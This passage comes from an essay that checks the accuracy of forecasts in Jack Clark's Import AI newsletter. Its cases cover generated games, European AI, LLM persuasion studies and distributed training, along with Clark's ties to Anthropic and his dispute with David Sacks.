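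For writers, the choice depends partly on time. Few people can find 15 to 20 hours a week for a newsletter, and a writer who can't should cover fewer papers before cutting the explanations. Shah's rule about what the authors would agree with adds almost no work, and it would also improve Clark's format.

His policy on criticism is harder to recommend outside a small research field. Specialists can often spot a weak paper, and they can ask the authors about it. General readers can do neither, so a commentator who writes for them should say when a paper is weak, after giving the authors a chance to reply.

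## How to check whether a note was right

A "Why this matters" note often contains a forecast, which readers can check later. Four steps are enough for most notes:

1. Write the claim down as one sentence. If it has two parts, write two.
2. Decide what would count against it before looking anything up. If nothing would, mark it too vague to test and stop there.
3. Read the paper and see whether it supports the claim for the same models, people and conditions.
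4. Find out what has happened since, and mark the claim as borne out, wrong or still open.

The second step matters because somebody who already knows the outcome can read almost any loose sentence as a hit. This step is easy for some claims. In *Import AI 410*, Clark covered an International Energy Agency projection that the world's data centre capacity would grow from about 100 gigawatts to about 225 in 2030. He expected this to be too conservative, so he was wrong if the 2030 figure is 225 or less. His ProgramBench forecast is harder to check because it has a date, the end of 2027, but its threshold is only "some very high score". A checker should pick a number now, say 90%, and stick to it.

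### Infinite games

In issue 92, from spring 2018, Clark covered six researchers who had generated new Super Mario levels with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce imitations by trying to fool another. A second program then searched the network's possible outputs for levels with particular properties. In his note, Clark suggested that companies would "perhaps" sell "infinite games" one day, and that these might adapt to each player's style.

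Because this prediction includes "perhaps" and has no date, nothing could prove it wrong. A testable version is that companies will sell games that AI generates as people play. On a generous reading, this came true within about two years. AI Dungeon, a text adventure that a language model writes in response to the player, had paying subscribers by 2020.

Games with graphics have taken longer, and this part of the claim is still open. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which Clark covers in issue 479, generates a world that people can move around in. They can change the weather or add a character by typing, while a second model checks that events in the scene follow sensibly. Google was offering it only to some trusted testers, with paying subscribers to follow, and Clark called it "quite janky".

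The Mario paper was weak evidence for any of this. Its network sometimes drew pipes with pieces missing, and it only arranged tiles for an ordinary game. Clark was right about the direction, but mostly because of techniques that came later. His forecast in issue 408, in 2025, was better because it gave a date and described a product that people would recognise. He expected that by the end of the decade a games console might be an interface to one neural network holding many games, which players could combine into new ones.

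### Europe

One issue before the Mario item, Clark wrote about a letter in which 25 European countries promised to coordinate their work on AI. He argued that China and the United States each had well-funded national research and hundreds of millions of people who shared a language. Unless European countries banded together, he thought, they would end up without any major AI companies, as in cloud computing, and would "therefore lack political and economic influence".

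The first of the note's two claims is that Europe won't have major AI companies unless it cooperates. This would be wrong only if Europe produced such companies without cooperating, and Clark doesn't say how much cooperation is enough. European countries have since passed a common AI law and built shared supercomputers, but they still have few leading developers. When the startup Mirendil announced a new model in autumn 2026, the four rivals that Clark listed in issue 478 were one American model and three Chinese ones. None came from France's Mistral, probably Europe's best-known developer. A single list is thin evidence, but it is consistent with Europe having few leading developers.

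Europe has ended up roughly where Clark feared, but this doesn't show that he was right about the reason. Europe may have cooperated too little, or cooperation may not have helped. The claim that it cooperated too little is too vague to test.

His second claim, that countries without major AI companies will lack influence, looks too strong. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for any company that sells powerful models in Europe, including American ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Europe would have more influence if it had a few leading AI developers, but it already has a fair amount.

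### "Superpersuasion is here"

In *Import AI 414*, Clark used these three words as the headline for an experiment on whether AI is more persuasive than people. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States through an online platform. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The best human persuaders earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee.

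When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers, and to 62.4% when human persuaders did.

The effect is real and the study was well designed, but "superpersuasion" suggests something well beyond the best human persuaders. Claude was compared with ordinary participants, who wrote about 14 words per chat to Claude's 70. Claude's lead also shrank from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about 4 on the last, apparently in part because people caught it misleading them. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. In the same situation, they went along with human persuaders almost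 as often as before. Clark does report the shrinking lead, as "one important caveat".

A later version of the paper adds a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. DeepSeek's overall lead over people, 62.6% to 59.3%, could be chance, but it was clearly better than people at arguing for wrong answers. Schoenegger and colleagues also changed the paper's title, which now begins with "When".

Other evidence from the time was weaker still. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including this one, with a total of 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. However, nine of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 and GPT-4 family models, and the results varied a lot between studies.

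Later evidence has supported the headline more strongly. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, newer AI systems also got people to give substantially more real money to charity than well-paid canvassers did. After coaching, expert persuaders could match the AI only when it was limited to human response speed and message length.

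The headline was therefore an overstatement in 2025 but is much closer to the truth now. A checker should record both judgments, because a reader who acted on the headline in 2025 had only the first study as evidence.

For the same reason, writers who draft notes with AI should apply step 3 to every sentence. "AI is more persuasive than people" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat online participants in a ten-question quiz" are very different claims, but a summary can substitute one for the other even if all its numbers are correct.

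### Training across separate data centres

Over many issues of Import AI, Clark has followed distributed training, in which computers in different places train one model together. His interest is largely political, because if the technique gets good enough, loose groups of organisations could build models that only a few rich companies can build today.

Clark has made some precise forecasts about distributed training. He predicted a distributed run of 30 billion parameters by April 2025, and in issue 409 he wrote "Prediction confirmed" because the startup Prime Intellect had just begun training INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion. Four issues later he published a correction. Prime Intellect had taken an existing model from Alibaba and trained it further, with gains so slight that they might be noise. Clark didn't revisit his claim that the forecast was confirmed. If he had meant a model trained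 from scratch, the forecast was narrowly wrong, since another startup, Nous, seemed to be training one with 40 billion parameters by the time of the correction.

He also forecast a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant AI's undated progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, describes a 72-billion-parameter run still under way, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, 2026) presented the finished model in March. The run had probably started by December. If so, the forecast was right by the standard Clark used in April, when he counted a run that had only just begun.

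| Model | Parameters | Chips | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion, from an existing model | not given | 18 contributors on three continents |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | about 160 | about 20 participants |
| Core Automation's model (2026) | 32 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 320 | one company, at two sites |

The larger question is whether any of this has allowed more people to build leading models. In issue 410, Clark covered a $50 million investment in Nous. He reasoned that more money could follow, which would speed up the technology and make distributed models more likely to compete with proprietary ones. Only the investment had happened when he wrote this, and the later steps were possibilities that each depended on the one before.

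Clark was more careful about Covenant-72B. Lidin calls it the largest run of its kind and stresses that anyone could join. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark agreed that distributed training could shift power away from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but only if it catches up with them. He called the model "a long way from the frontier", because companies train their best models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

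Clark's figures support him. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it used about four-fifths of the training compute of Chinchilla, a model released four years earlier. It scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on a standard knowledge test, 67.1 to 65.7, with a little over half the compute. This is impressive, though better data probably helped, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

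Core Automation's run, in issue 480, is evidence that a startup may be able to get around the shortage of compute by joining clusters in the United States and Asia. It doesn't support Clark's political argument, which depends on models being spread over more owners, because a single company controlled the run.

By late 2026, no one new had reached the frontier through distributed training. Clark said this could happen if distributed training caught up, and that claim is still unresolved.

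One reader checked the Covenant item against the paper. In *Permissionless Scaling*, thinkingaides credits Clark with bringing out how far the model is from the frontier, a crucial detail that the researchers had buried. The blogger had also given the newsletter to the AI models Gemini and GPT. Both rated the study worth a look, and the blogger suspected that Clark's coverage had influenced them. Someone who uses AI to check a note should give it the paper without the note, because otherwise its agreement may come from the note rather than the paper.

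### From four cases to a record

Four hand-picked cases can't give an accuracy rate. Someone who wants one could draw 50 issue numbers at random, write down each claim and its test before looking up any outcomes, and ask a second person to mark the claims independently. They should also count the notes too vague to test, since a commentator can avoid being wrong by making only vague claims.

It would also help to mark timing and size separately. In a 2024 essay that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Clark argues that well-informed forecasts about AI risks tend to come true eventually, but he thinks forecasters have "a poor record" on timing, scale and severity. He calls this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify policy now. The superpersuasion headline in his own newsletter is a fair example.

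### Clark's interest

Clark helps lead Anthropic, and he writes about its products, its rivals and the policies it wants. The company has been publicly traded since November 2026, so investors may have reason to read his notes too.

This can cause two problems. A claim may be wrong, which the four steps can catch. The choice of items may also be one-sided, and the steps can't detect that because every item could be accurate. The Covenant note shows why it helps to separate these problems. Its claim that distributed training is far behind suits Anthropic, but the claim is true, and anyone can check it by counting the chips.

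The item on pacing AI progress in issue 467 is a harder case. About 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Clark prints their statement in full, so his report contains no error. In his note, he calls such statements "an essential prerequisite" for dealing with problems of this kind.

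Clark mentions that Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, but doesn't remind readers in the item that he himself co-founded the company. He also doesn't mention that anyone opposed the letter. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi supports pacing but describes people who opposed the letter because they want AI to go fast, and concedes there are reasons to worry about giving any group control over the pace.

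It isn't clear whether slower development would help or hurt Anthropic. The company would lose sales, but a slowdown that applied to everybody could also protect its lead. Clark also includes items that don't support urgency. The same issue covers the experiment in which researchers rejected both papers by an AI agent, and he concludes that "the singularity could be delayed".

Clark is inconsistent about disclosing his connection to Anthropic. In issue 409 he defends a startup against critics in the AI safety community, and acknowledges that some readers will dismiss this because of where he works. In the IEA item he supports his doubts about the projection with a figure from Anthropic's submission to the US government, which said the country would need about 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 to train frontier models. He also cites higher estimates from Berkeley, which are better support.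 He names Anthropic but doesn't mention his connection to it, which he could disclose with one sentence in each such item.

### The dispute with David Sacks

Clark's interest became the subject of a public argument in October 2025. He had said in a published essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

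David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups.

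Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder, and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He complained of "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions and pointed out that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and that tens of thousands of startups were its customers.

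The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, at least for this law. It doesn't show Anthropic's motives, and no document from Anthropic could. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), who has long experience of corporate claims, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. Sacks had his own interests as an investor. The argument was still going on in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that license drivers.

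Readers can judge Clark's claims without knowing his motives, because neither sincerity nor self-interest determines whether a claim is true. The line about a "mysterious creature" fails at step 2 because no observation would count against it.

In an interview with Politico, Clark forecast AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Willison (2025), in a blog post about the interview titled *Politico*, says he tends to ignore this much hype about the future, especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy. But he takes Clark more seriously than many other sources because of his "excellent long-running newsletter". The forecast now looks about right for mathematics. The rejected papers are some evidence against it for research in general, though they came from a model that was already behind the best models by the autumn.

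Willison's reason is sensible, since someone who has explained hundreds of papers in public has given people many chances to catch mistakes. But his reason depends on readers checking the explanations.

### Did the notes change anything?

Showing that people read the notes is much easier than showing that anyone acted on them. Sacks replied to an essay, not to a note about a paper. Willison changed how much he trusts Clark, and thinkingaides read a paper after seeing it in the newsletter, but none of these responses is a decision by a government or a laboratory.

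Clark's own speeches are the most direct known way for the ideas in the notes to reach policymakers. In October 2026 he gave a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and he told subscribers that such speeches "draw heavily from the newsletter". But the audience would have heard the argument in person from a co-founder of Anthropic, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the notes from the effect of his position. Better evidence would be a policy document that cites a note, or an official who can say what they had planned to do before reading one.
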